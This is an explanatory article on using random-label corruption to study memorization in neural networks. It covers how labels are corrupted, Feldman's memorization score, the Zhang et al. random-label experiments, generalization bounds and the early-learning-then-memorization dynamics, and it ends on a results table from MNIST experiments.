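# Random-label corruption as a probe of memorization in neural networks

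## What does it mean to corrupt labels, and to memorize an example?

Random-label corruption is a method for studying memorization in neural networks. A researcher takes a dataset in which every example has a correct answer, called its label, replaces some or all of the labels with random ones, and trains a network on the result. Because a random label has no connection to its example, no pattern in the rest of the data can help the network predict it. If the network reproduces the label anyway, it must have stored something about that one example. The method became prominent after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) applied it to standard image-recognition networks. Researchers have since also used it to model the difficult examples in ordinary datasets.

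### How a network learns to classify images

MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each example consists of a small greyscale image and a label that identifies the digit as one of ten classes ("0" to "9"). The network learns from 60,000 of these examples, called the training set. Researchers hold back the other 10,000, called the test set, to test the network on images it has never seen.

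Given an image, the network outputs a probability for each of the ten classes and predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how badly those probabilities match the label. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p* for one example, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the label. It is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

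Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's parameters, which number several hundred thousand even in a small network. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The gradient adds up contributions from individual examples, so each image moves the parameters towards a better fit to its own label. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one full pass through the training set is called an epoch.

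A network can fit its training set very well and still do poorly on the test set. The generalization gap is the difference between its accuracies on the two sets. A model overfits when it follows accidental patterns in its training data so closely that its performance on new data suffers. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) insist in *SoK*, a survey of competing definitions of memorization, that memorization is different from overfitting. The generalization gap is an average over a whole dataset, so it cannot identify which examples a model memorized. Memorizing certain rare examples can even improve performance on new data.

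### The corruption procedure

The experiment has six steps.

1. Choose a corruption rate, the share of training examples that will receive a random label.
2. Select that share of the examples at random. Zhang and colleagues made an independent random choice for each image. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, instead selected the same share of every class.
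3. Draw a new label for each selected example.
4. Keep the new labels fixed for the whole of training. A fresh draw at every epoch would leave the network nothing stable to memorize.
5. Train the network as usual, and leave the test labels alone.
6. Score the corrupted and the pristine examples separately.

A corrupted example is one whose randomly drawn label is wrong. A pristine example still has its correct label in a dataset where other labels are wrong. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) uses "pristine" and "corrupt" in this sense. The corruption rate counts only the errors that the researcher adds. A dataset without added corruption is called clean, but MNIST and most other common benchmarks contain some labelling errors of their own, as *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) points out.

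In the third step, the researcher must choose whether the new label can be the true one. The original procedure draws from all the classes, including the true one, so some examples get their own label back. At a corruption rate of 25% on MNIST, the researcher selects 15,000 of the 60,000 images. Each has a one in ten chance of drawing its true class, so about 1,500 stay correct and 13,500, or 22.5% of the training set, become wrong. For a rate *p* and *C* classes, the expected share of wrong labels is *p*(*C* − 1)/*C*, a conversion that Baygorrea and Gomes also give. At a rate of 100%, about a tenth of the MNIST labels stay right by chance. That share would be about 0.1% with the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and about half with two classes.

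Some researchers prevent labels from staying correct by chance by drawing only from the wrong classes, so that a 25% corruption rate makes exactly 25% of the labels wrong. However, this leaks information about the true class. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) explain the problem with three classes, *a*, *b* and *c*, in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. If a corrupted image can never keep its true label, then a corrupted image labeled *a* must belong to *b* or *c*. Features that help to recognize *b* and *c* therefore also help to predict the label *a*. The network can partly fit the corrupted labels by learning what the classes look like, so a good fit is no longer evidence of memorization alone.

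Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs at a corruption rate of 100%. They tested three rules for assigning the new labels, with ten runs for each. Under the shuffling rule, the selected examples exchange labels among themselves, which preserves the number of examples in each class.

| Rule for the new label | Wrong labels at a 25% rate | Wrong labels at a 100% rate | Assigned labels fitted (100% rate) | Test accuracy (100% rate) |
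|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from all ten classes | 22.5% | 90% | 86% | 10.1% |
| Shuffle the selected labels | about 22.5% | about 90% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Draw from the nine wrong classes | 25% | 100% | 96% | 0.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the test set, but the network scored 0.5%. A score that far below chance shows that the network had learned to recognize the digits well enough to avoid the right answer almost every time. The labels were also easier to fit, at 96% against 86%. Baygorrea and Gomes conclude that studies using this rule at full corruption may be studying a learnable task.

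At lower corruption rates, it mostly doesn't matter whether labels are redrawn from all classes or flipped to wrong ones. The conversion formula implies that redrawing 25% of ten-class labels gives a training set with the same statistics as flipping 22.5%. The two rules differ in what the network can learn only when more than 90% of the labels are wrong, a level that redrawing from all ten classes cannot reach. Stephenson and colleagues keep examples whose redrawn labels happen to be correct in the randomized group, so that the group's labels stay independent of its images, whereas Chatterjee counts them as pristine. This difference alone can slightly change the published accuracies on "random" examples.

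### Two ways to define memorization

One definition of memorization is the share of corrupted examples for which the network predicts the assigned, wrong label. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) plots this outcome separately from two others, in which the network predicts the true class or some other wrong class. Stephenson and colleagues detect predictions of the true class by scoring the same images twice, once against the labels used in training and once against the correct labels. If an image of a cat was labelled "dog" in training, the second scoring counts a prediction of "cat" as a success.

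The count needs a correction when nearly all labels are wrong, because a network that has memorized nothing will still match some assigned labels by chance. After one epoch on MNIST with every label wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes's networks matched 12.1% of the assigned labels, against an estimated chance level of 11.2%. They subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible gain over chance: (0.121 − 0.112)/(1 − 0.112), or about 1%. At a corruption rate of 20%, the chance level was only 0.5%, because a network that recognizes digits rarely predicts one particular wrong class.

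The other definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and works for any labelled example, corrupted or not. It asks how much the network's answer depends on having seen the example. For an image *x* with training label *y*, the memorization score is

P(the model gives *y* to *x*, when *x* was in the training set) − P(the model gives *y* to *x*, when it was not).

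The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the network's starting parameters. The score is usually between 0 and 1. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

A network will almost certainly classify a plainly written "1" from the clean MNIST training set correctly, whether or not it trained on that image, because thousands of other training images show the same stroke. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks reached 100% training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy on clean MNIST. If we treat test images as left-out training images, the average memorization score is about 1.000 − 0.985 = 0.015, and a plain "1" should score lower.

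Suppose the same image is labeled "6" in a dataset where a fifth of the labels are wrong. By the end of training on such data, the networks gave 97.9% of corrupted images their assigned label. Final test accuracy was 85.5%, so if the remaining 14.5% is spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a network that never saw this image would answer "6" with a probability of about 1.6%. The score is roughly 0.979 − 0.016 = 0.96. This calculation applies group averages to a single image, but the difference from 0.015 is far larger than any error this could introduce.

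In the same runs, training accuracy on pristine examples works out at about 99.5%, and accuracy on unseen images was 85.5%, which implies an average memorization score near 0.14 for pristine examples. Wrong labels on other images make a correctly labelled image harder to predict, so including that image in the training set matters more than it would in a clean dataset.

Computing Feldman's score directly means removing one example, retraining the network many times, and repeating this for every example. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that this would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This estimates a slightly different quantity, the score averaged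 over random subsets of the data, but it makes the definition usable on real datasets. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had estimates of 0.3 or more.

Neither definition captures everything a network retains. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) keeps each image's true label and adds a second, random one. Only a small extra output layer trains on the random labels, learning to predict them from the network's internal description of each image. In an ImageNet network, this layer reached about 70% accuracy. Internal descriptions can thus be specific enough to tell individual images apart even when the network trains on correct labels. An ordinary image could have a Feldman score near zero and still be identifiable in this way, so the meaning of a reported "memorization" result depends on which measure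 the study used.

All of these definitions concern the class a model chooses for a supplied input. A language model that recites its training text produces the stored content itself. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this case under separate definitions, based on whether a prompt can extract a given string.

### Kinds of hard example

Feldman's score lets us compare corrupted examples with hard clean examples, which are correctly labelled but which networks learn late, or often get wrong when they are left out of training. "Hard" covers several situations, though, and Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, complain that the literature leaves the word vague and ill-defined.

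An atypical example has a correct label but resembles few others of its class. A "7" with a bar through its stem is atypical in a collection where most writers leave the bar out. It would be easy to learn if the collection had more barred sevens. Seedat and colleagues distinguish such examples from outliers, which do not belong in the data, such as a photograph of a dog among the digits.

Other examples are difficult because they are ambiguous. A "4" whose top nearly closes may look just as much like a "9", and careful readers would disagree about it no matter how many fours and nines they had seen. The label records which digit the writer meant, but readers can't determine that from the image alone.

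An example can also be complex, meaning that its label follows from the image by a rule the network can learn, but one more intricate than the rules that suffice for most of the class. Becker and colleagues cite Baldock and colleagues (2021), who found that networks first captured simple patterns common to many examples and only later fitted the more complex ones. Complexity and rarity often go together, but a class may contain thousands of images that are all hard to tell from a neighbouring class.

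A mislabelled example has a wrong label because of human or automatic error. Seedat and colleagues divide these errors by how the wrong label arises. It may be equally likely to be any other class, or it may depend on the true class or on the individual image, as when an annotator mistakes a car for a truck but would never mistake it for a dog. Deliberate corruption normally produces the first pattern. The image in a corrupted example is usually ordinary, and only the label makes the example difficult.

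A high memorization score does not distinguish rare but valid examples from mislabelled ones. Feldman and Zhang found atypical examples mixed with outliers and mislabelled ones among the highest-scoring images in their datasets. *APEX* (2026), a paper on probing networks through their internal activity, draws on earlier work to warn that treating rare but valid examples and noisy ones alike obscures what memorization means. More data can resolve the uncertainty about a valid example, but it cannot make a random label predictable from the image. A network may need to memorize both the barred "7" and the plain "1" labelled "6", but it is unclear how much the way it fits the second can reveal about how it fits the first, or about how it fits examples that are ambiguous, complex or mislabelled by accident.

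## What does training on entirely random labels show?

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on entirely random labels to test the standard explanations of why networks generalize. They showed that networks can fit such labels. Later researchers studied what networks learn when they fit random labels, and how much they memorize when the labels are true.

### The original experiment

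Zhang and colleagues used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in a thousand classes. For CIFAR-10 they trained two convolutional networks and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns, while MLPs are plainer networks in which each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The two convolutional networks were smaller versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known image classifiers. All four networks had between 1.2 and 1.8 million parameters. For ImageNet they used the full-size Inception V3.

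Each design trained on true labels and, with the same learning rate, on random ones. These are the accuracies without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting:

| Network and dataset | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
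| MLP with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test images than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. They still fitted their training sets almost as well as networks trained on the true labels did. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor.

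Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on images with their pixels all scrambled in the same way, images that were each scrambled differently, and images replaced with random noise. The networks fitted all three versions. The small Inception started fitting sooner on the individually scrambled images and on pure noise than it did on intact photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

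Regularization, a set of safeguards against overfitting, made less difference than expected from theory. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops. With all three, Inception V3 reached 77.84% test accuracy on the true ImageNet labels. It reached 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none. The 18-point loss is substantial, but a network that gets 59.80% right among a thousand classes is still generalizing. On random labels, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the training set even with weight decay and dropout. One network, the small AlexNet, failed to fit random labels under weight decay.

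Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. Their evidence for "not sufficient" is incomplete, because their results tables include no random-label run with data augmentation, the form of regularization that helped most on ImageNet.

### Why the usual guarantee becomes empty

Statistical learning theory had attributed generalization to limited capacity. A network design defines a model class, the set of functions it can compute as its parameters vary. If the class is small, a function from it is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck, so a good fit is evidence that the function will also work on new data.

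Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how well a class can fit coin flips. Suppose there are two classes, written +1 and −1, and *n* training images *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. Flip a fair coin for each image to get a random label σᵢ, also +1 or −1. For a function *h* in the model class *H*, the product σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ) is +1 if the function matches the coin and −1 if it does not. The complexity is

R(*H*) = the average over coin flips of [ the maximum over *h* in *H* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ) ].

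A class with only one function scores 0, because that function matches half of the coin flips on average, while a class that can fit every possible labelling scores 1.

The complexity enters a guarantee that Becker and colleagues quote from a standard textbook. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, every function in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + R(*H*) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)).

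For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. With zero training error, a complexity of 0.05 would guarantee an error on new data below 7%, but a complexity of 1 guarantees only an error below 101.8%, which is true of any classifier.

The experiments used ten or a thousand classes rather than two, but Zhang and colleagues consider the two-class version straightforward and expect a complexity close to 1. They reason similarly about the VC dimension, another standard measure of capacity, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way.

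Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. The construction projects each example onto a different number and sorts the examples by that number. Each example gets one hidden unit, which outputs zero for every earlier example. The first example therefore activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can then be set in order, because each weight can fit the next example's label without changing the outputs for earlier examples. Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, so *d* is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 parameters. The networks they trained had more than ten times as many.

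However, a theorem about what parameters could do does not rule out that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the model class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the original paper, call the size of this reachable part the effective capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the experiment rules out a small effective capacity. If the effective capacity were small, training error would be close to test error. Random labels raise test error to chance, so training error would also have to be high, but in the experiment it was close to zero.

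### What follows for theories of generalization

Capacity cannot explain why these networks generalize, because the same architecture, trained by the same procedure, generalizes from the true labels and memorizes the random ones. Zhang and colleagues use this result to test any proposed explanation. A measure that takes the same value in both runs cannot account for the difference between them. Uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced, fails this test because its definition ignores the labels.

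None of this refutes the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theory guarantees generalization for algorithms with limited capacity, but other algorithms may still generalize. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likewise interprets the result as ruling out bounds that depend only on the network's design.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the experiment never called for new theory at all. An older kind of bound replaces the capacity of the whole class with a penalty on the function that training actually found:

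error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)).

Here P(*h*) is the weight the analyst gives the function *h* before seeing the data, and the weights of all functions sum to at most one. Wilson gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. A network that compresses into a small file therefore gets a small penalty, no matter how many other functions the same architecture could compute.

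This bound passes the test. There are 10ⁿ ways to label *n* images with ten classes, and each function fits only one of them. For a typical random labelling, the functions that fit it have a total weight of roughly 10⁻ⁿ or less. The square root is then at least √(ln(10)/2), or about 1.07, so the bound is empty, as it should be. On true labels, the penalty can be much smaller. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, a statistical method that is not a neural network, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalize reasonably well.

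Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, because the length of a function's description depends on the encoding. Wilson's bound is still valid, since it holds for any encoding fixed in advance. But it is informative only if that encoding gives short descriptions to the functions that training finds, and it doesn't explain why training on real photographs finds such functions.

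The experiment also doesn't show that networks fit real data the way they fit random labels, and there is some evidence that they don't. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the comparison with several kinds of network and measured the effective rank of the inner layers, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's weights act. This rank was low with true labels and much higher with random ones. The next section covers datasets that mix true and random labels, which show the difference more directly.

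### Is a memorizing network a lookup table?

Networks do not memorize exactly as a table would, though how much they differ is still unclear. A table, the simplest model of memorization, stores each image next to its label. It would not help in learning about other images, and the effort of storing one entry would not depend on the number of others.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then trained it further on 25,000 different images, with either true labels or new random ones. In both cases it learned faster than a network trained from scratch. Larger weights can account for part of such a gain, because training enlarges the weights and so changes the effective size of later steps. But the advantage remained after Maennel and colleagues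 rescaled the weights to their original size.

Maennel and colleagues traced it to the statistics of the images. A filter in the first layer is applied to small patches, perhaps three pixels by three, and its weights form a vector of the same size as a patch. Patches of photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. Overall brightness, for example, varies more than fine checkerboard patterns. The main directions of variation are called principal components. The researchers proved, for idealized inputs, that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the filters with those of the data. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the starting weights nor the labels have a preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained filters must come from the images.

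In a follow-up experiment, researchers replaced the trained filters with random ones that had the same covariance (overall pattern of variation). In a simple network, this recovered almost all of the gain. The new filters held no record of any particular image or label, so they carried over only general information about what photographs look like.

With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same procedure slowed later learning instead of speeding it up. Units in the later layers had become so specialized to the memorized images that many did not activate on new ones. The problem was smaller in wider networks. Even where learning was faster, final test accuracy on true labels was lower than for a network trained from scratch.

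Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured more exactly how much training on one random labelling speeds up training on another. They trained a network with six convolutional layers on two random labellings of CIFAR-10 in turn. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each epoch on the first labelling saved about one epoch on the second. Drawing new labels at every epoch of the first stage removed the benefit.

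Yu and Guth also found that training first on images of random pixels helped, and for a while it helped more than the same number of epochs on the second task itself. Random pixels have none of the statistics of photographs, so alignment with those statistics, the explanation from 2020, cannot fully explain the gain. The weights of the last layer had grown more than twentyfold during training on random labels, and this growth alone explained the last layer's share of the gain. The convolutional layers kept their share after rescaling, and their covariance accounted for only part of it. These results come from one network design and one dataset.

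Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting parameters. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both sets. If the networks trained on random labels had given each test image the label of the most similar training image, and had all measured similarity in the same way, they would have agreed on the test images too.

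Random labels thus determine a network's answers on the training images, while most of its other answers depend on its random initialization. The networks still disagreed slightly less than they would have if their answers had been independent, whereas networks trained on random pixels disagreed at close to that rate.

Attri and Guth also tested whether examples are stored separately. They trained on subsets of between 3,125 and 50,000 images and counted the epochs, and so the presentations per image, needed to reach 95% training accuracy. The counts followed the formula

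*t*₉₅ = *a* + *b*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of training images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, *a* was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of *b* was nearly the same in all three cases, between 72,000 and 78,000. If we take *b* as 75,000, a randomly labelled image needs about 59 presentations in the smallest subset and about 36 in the full dataset.

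A table with separate entries would need the same number of presentations per image at every dataset size, and Attri and Guth conclude that the network does not learn even arbitrary associations independently. Their formula also allows a more modest reading. Multiplied by *n*, it gives the total number of presentations as *a* × *n* + *b*, where *a* is a fixed number per image and *b* is about 75,000 presentations, or some 700 training steps, that each run needs to get started, whatever the labels are. A larger dataset spreads these start-up presentations over more images. On this reading, the examples jointly contribute to the start-up phase, but learning one need not help the network learn the others after that.

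The experiment is inconclusive because each point is a single run, and Attri and Guth offer the formula only as a description of their data. They don't settle on a mechanism, but they name the alignment of gradients between examples as one candidate. Gradient alignment also matters for the later comparison with hard clean examples.

The examples also share storage space. In the same experiments, doubling the randomly labelled dataset required a network about a third wider. A network trained on random labels therefore resembles a lookup table in that its answers are arbitrary, but it stores them in weights that also capture the statistics of the images.

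### From what a network can do to what it does

Training on random labels replaces the network's task, so it cannot show how much the network memorizes when it has something real to learn. To address this, Becker and colleagues added an output layer, or head, that predicts random labels while the rest of the network trains on true ones. The head's accuracy depends on the internal description of images that training on true labels produced, whereas Rademacher complexity involves a maximum over every function the network could compute.

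The ImageNet network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them through 12 layers. Its head, a single layer of weights, chose among 100,000 random labels, each shared by about 13 images. Accuracy was roughly 70%, compared with 0.001% by chance. The head failed to fit the labels when attached to an untrained network, so it could not have reached this accuracy alone. It also failed when attached after the first layer, with accuracy close to zero, but accuracy rose when it was attached after later layers. The first layer's output still holds plenty of detail about the image, but the head can't use that detail to pick out individual images until later layers have processed it.

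The 70% depends on the size of the head, and it rose when every image was given its own label, so it should not be read as the share of ImageNet that the network has memorized. It also measures something different from Feldman's memorization score. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.08 on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

The head's accuracy shows that image-specific detail is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Becker and colleagues tried to remove the detail. While the head learned to predict the random labels, they penalized the rest of the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet, the best setting raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy. When they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, leaving nothing to memorize, the same penalty brought no improvement.

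On CIFAR-100, even a mild penalty lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed the same. A vision transformer also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the cause is the dataset rather than the type of network. Becker and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how well the training images cover each class. A network deprived of image-specific detail relies on features the images share. These are real features of the class when coverage is good, but they may be coincidental when there are too few images to cover the class well, and memorizing individual images then works better.

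Three further experiments on ImageNet fit this account. The penalty raised test accuracy only when a large part of the dataset was available. In a version with very uneven class sizes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. When some labels were wrong, so that memorizing them could only do harm, the penalty brought substantial gains. In the CIFAR-100 result, near-copies are a factor as well as coverage. The training set contains near-copies of some test images, which directly rewards memorization, and the penalty did less damage after the copies were replaced.

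Reduced memorization alone also does not explain the 1.5-point gain on ImageNet. Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only at the last layer. A new head trained on that layer recovered just 14.65% of the random labels, so the detail was gone from there. But heads attached to layers 2 to 6 recovered more of the labels than before, so part of the memorization had moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalized all 12 layers, the heads detected little memorization at any of them, and the gain in test accuracy disappeared.

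## When only some labels are random, what does a network learn first?

An image classifier trained on partly random labels usually fits the correctly labeled examples first. For a while it also assigns most mislabeled images to their true class, because the patterns it has learned from the correctly labeled examples apply to them too. Later it switches to predicting the wrong labels it was given for those images. Accuracy on unseen images peaks between these two phases and then falls.

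In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 20% and 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while accuracy on the training labels was still low. They also measured the share of held-out images whose predicted class could be changed by an alteration too small for a person to notice. This share rose sharply as the networks moved on to fitting the random labels, which suggests that fitting the noise requires a more complex boundary between the classes.

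Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, found the same two phases in a larger network, ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. But Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, saw networks fit wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones in arithmetic tasks, and in early training on MNIST when every step used the whole training set.

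### Random data has almost no easy or hard examples

Arpit and colleagues also asked whether some examples are reliably easier than others. They trained a multilayer perceptron for one epoch, repeated this 100 times with different starting parameters and data orders, and recorded how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. They did this for real data, real images with random labels, and random noise in place of the images.

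On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. On random data, the success rates of different examples were much closer together. Some spread is unavoidable with 100 runs, even if all examples are equally hard. If each example had a 10% chance of being classified correctly, the number of correct runs would average 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. A calculation of this kind accounted for nearly all the spread for noise images, but left somewhat more unexplained for real images with random labels. Arpit and colleagues interpret the remainder as a sign that the network still used some shared patterns. Similar photographs that happened to get the same label would produce this effect.

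Arpit and colleagues also calculated how strongly each example seen earlier in training affected the later loss. In a small network trained on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, only a minority of real examples had a large influence, while almost every example did when the data were random.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, compared the order in which separate networks learn the same data. They trained 27 networks of one design on ImageNet. After a few epochs, either nearly all the networks classified a given image correctly or nearly all got it wrong, for most images. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first. Networks of different designs also learned in a similar order, but AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, did not, so the order cannot come from the images alone.

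When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, different networks memorized the examples in different orders. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) disputes this, reporting agreement among five networks even with random labels. The disagreement is unresolved, though the small leftover spread in the 2017 experiment is consistent with a weak shared order.

An example is easy to learn when many other examples support its label. Full randomization removes that support from all examples about equally, so almost none are much easier or harder than the rest. Corrupted examples stand out as hard only in a mixed dataset, where the network learns a different label for similar images from the clean examples. Comparing corrupted examples with hard clean ones therefore requires partial corruption.

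Because networks fit real and random data differently, a regularizer might slow one more than the other. Arpit and colleagues tested several regularizers at many strengths on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either true or fully random labels. Dropout was the most effective and could sharply reduce the share of random labels that the network fitted while barely changing accuracy on real held-out images. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network had fitted 91% of random labels despite dropout and weight decay, but a regularizer that fails at one setting can still limit memorization when tuned. Because the real and random labels were in separate training runs, Arpit and colleagues' comparison does not directly show how dropout affects correctly labeled examples in a dataset that also contains corrupted ones.

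### Why the pristine examples come first

Liu and colleagues proved that early learning and later memorization both occur in a linear classifier, a model with no hidden layers. Their data form two clusters in *p* dimensions. Points with true label +1 scatter randomly around a vector **v**, and points with true label −1 scatter randomly around −**v**. With probability Δ, a point receives a label drawn at random from the two classes, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong.

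The classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the sign of θ·**x**. A good classifier has a θ that points along **v**. Gradient descent moves θ in the direction

average over examples of ½ (ε*ᵢ* − tanh(θ·**x***ᵢ*)) **x***ᵢ*,

where ε*ᵢ* is the training label. The tanh function turns the classifier's output into a number between −1 and +1, so the bracket measures how far the prediction is from the label. The proof follows this bracket through training.

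1. At the start, the predictions are close to zero and every bracket has a size of about 1. All examples therefore pull about equally hard. A correctly labelled example pulls θ towards **v** and a wrongly labelled one pulls it towards −**v**. At Δ = 40%, 80% of the labels are right and 20% are wrong, so the net pull is towards **v**. The pulls from the random scatter mostly cancel.
2. As θ turns towards **v**, the predictions approach the true labels. The brackets shrink for correctly labelled examples, which the classifier now fits, and grow for wrongly labelled ones.
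3. Eventually, the smaller group with the larger brackets offsets the larger group. If we ignore the scatter and write *m* for the size of the typical prediction, the two pulls along **v** balance when 0.8(1 − *m*) = 0.2(1 + *m*), or *m* = 0.6. Each wrongly labelled example then pulls four times as hard as a correctly labelled one.
4. The remaining gradient points mostly in directions other than **v**, where each example has its own random scatter. With enough dimensions, the classifier can use these individual differences to fit every wrong label.

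The formal theorem covers the beginning and end of this process, but not the time at which the wrong labels take over. Early in training, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples, scored against their true classes, rises from about 50% to above 99.99%. Meanwhile, the average squared bracket falls by at least 0.05 for correct labels and rises by at least 0.05 for wrong ones. If training continues forever, the classifier memorizes all the labels.

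The theorem also requires the number of dimensions, *p*, to exceed the number of correctly labelled examples. For 50,000 images at Δ = 40%, that means more than 40,000 dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. A neural network has far more parameters with which to tell images apart, and wrong labels enter its gradient as they do in the linear model, through the difference between prediction and label. The theorem shows that the two phases do not depend on depth, but extending it from the linear model to a deep network is an analogy.

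*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the theory to a two-layer convolutional network. Each artificial input has one patch with a class signal and another with random noise. The proof splits the network's weights into a part that responds to the signal and parts that respond to the noise patches of particular training examples. At the end of the first stage of training, the signal part is larger, and the network predicts the true class of every training example, including those with corrupted labels. In the second stage, the noise parts become larger than the signal part for a fixed fraction of the corrupted examples, and the network predicts their wrong labels.

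This result depends on a particular balance between signal strength and dataset size. The proof that test error then rises also assumes that test inputs reuse noise patches from the training set. The prediction held for a standard convolutional network trained on real images from two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped and then climbed gradually to 100%.

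### When memorization begins

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the timing of both phases on MNIST. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units ten times at each corruption rate. They drew the new labels only from the wrong classes, so the corruption rates in this table equal the shares of wrong labels.

| Corruption rate | Corrupted examples given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (average epoch) | 10% memorized by epoch | 50% memorized by epoch | 90% memorized by epoch | Memorized at epoch 200 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
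|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks had memorized at most 3% of the corrupted examples. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then began falling before substantial memorization started around epochs 10 to 12.

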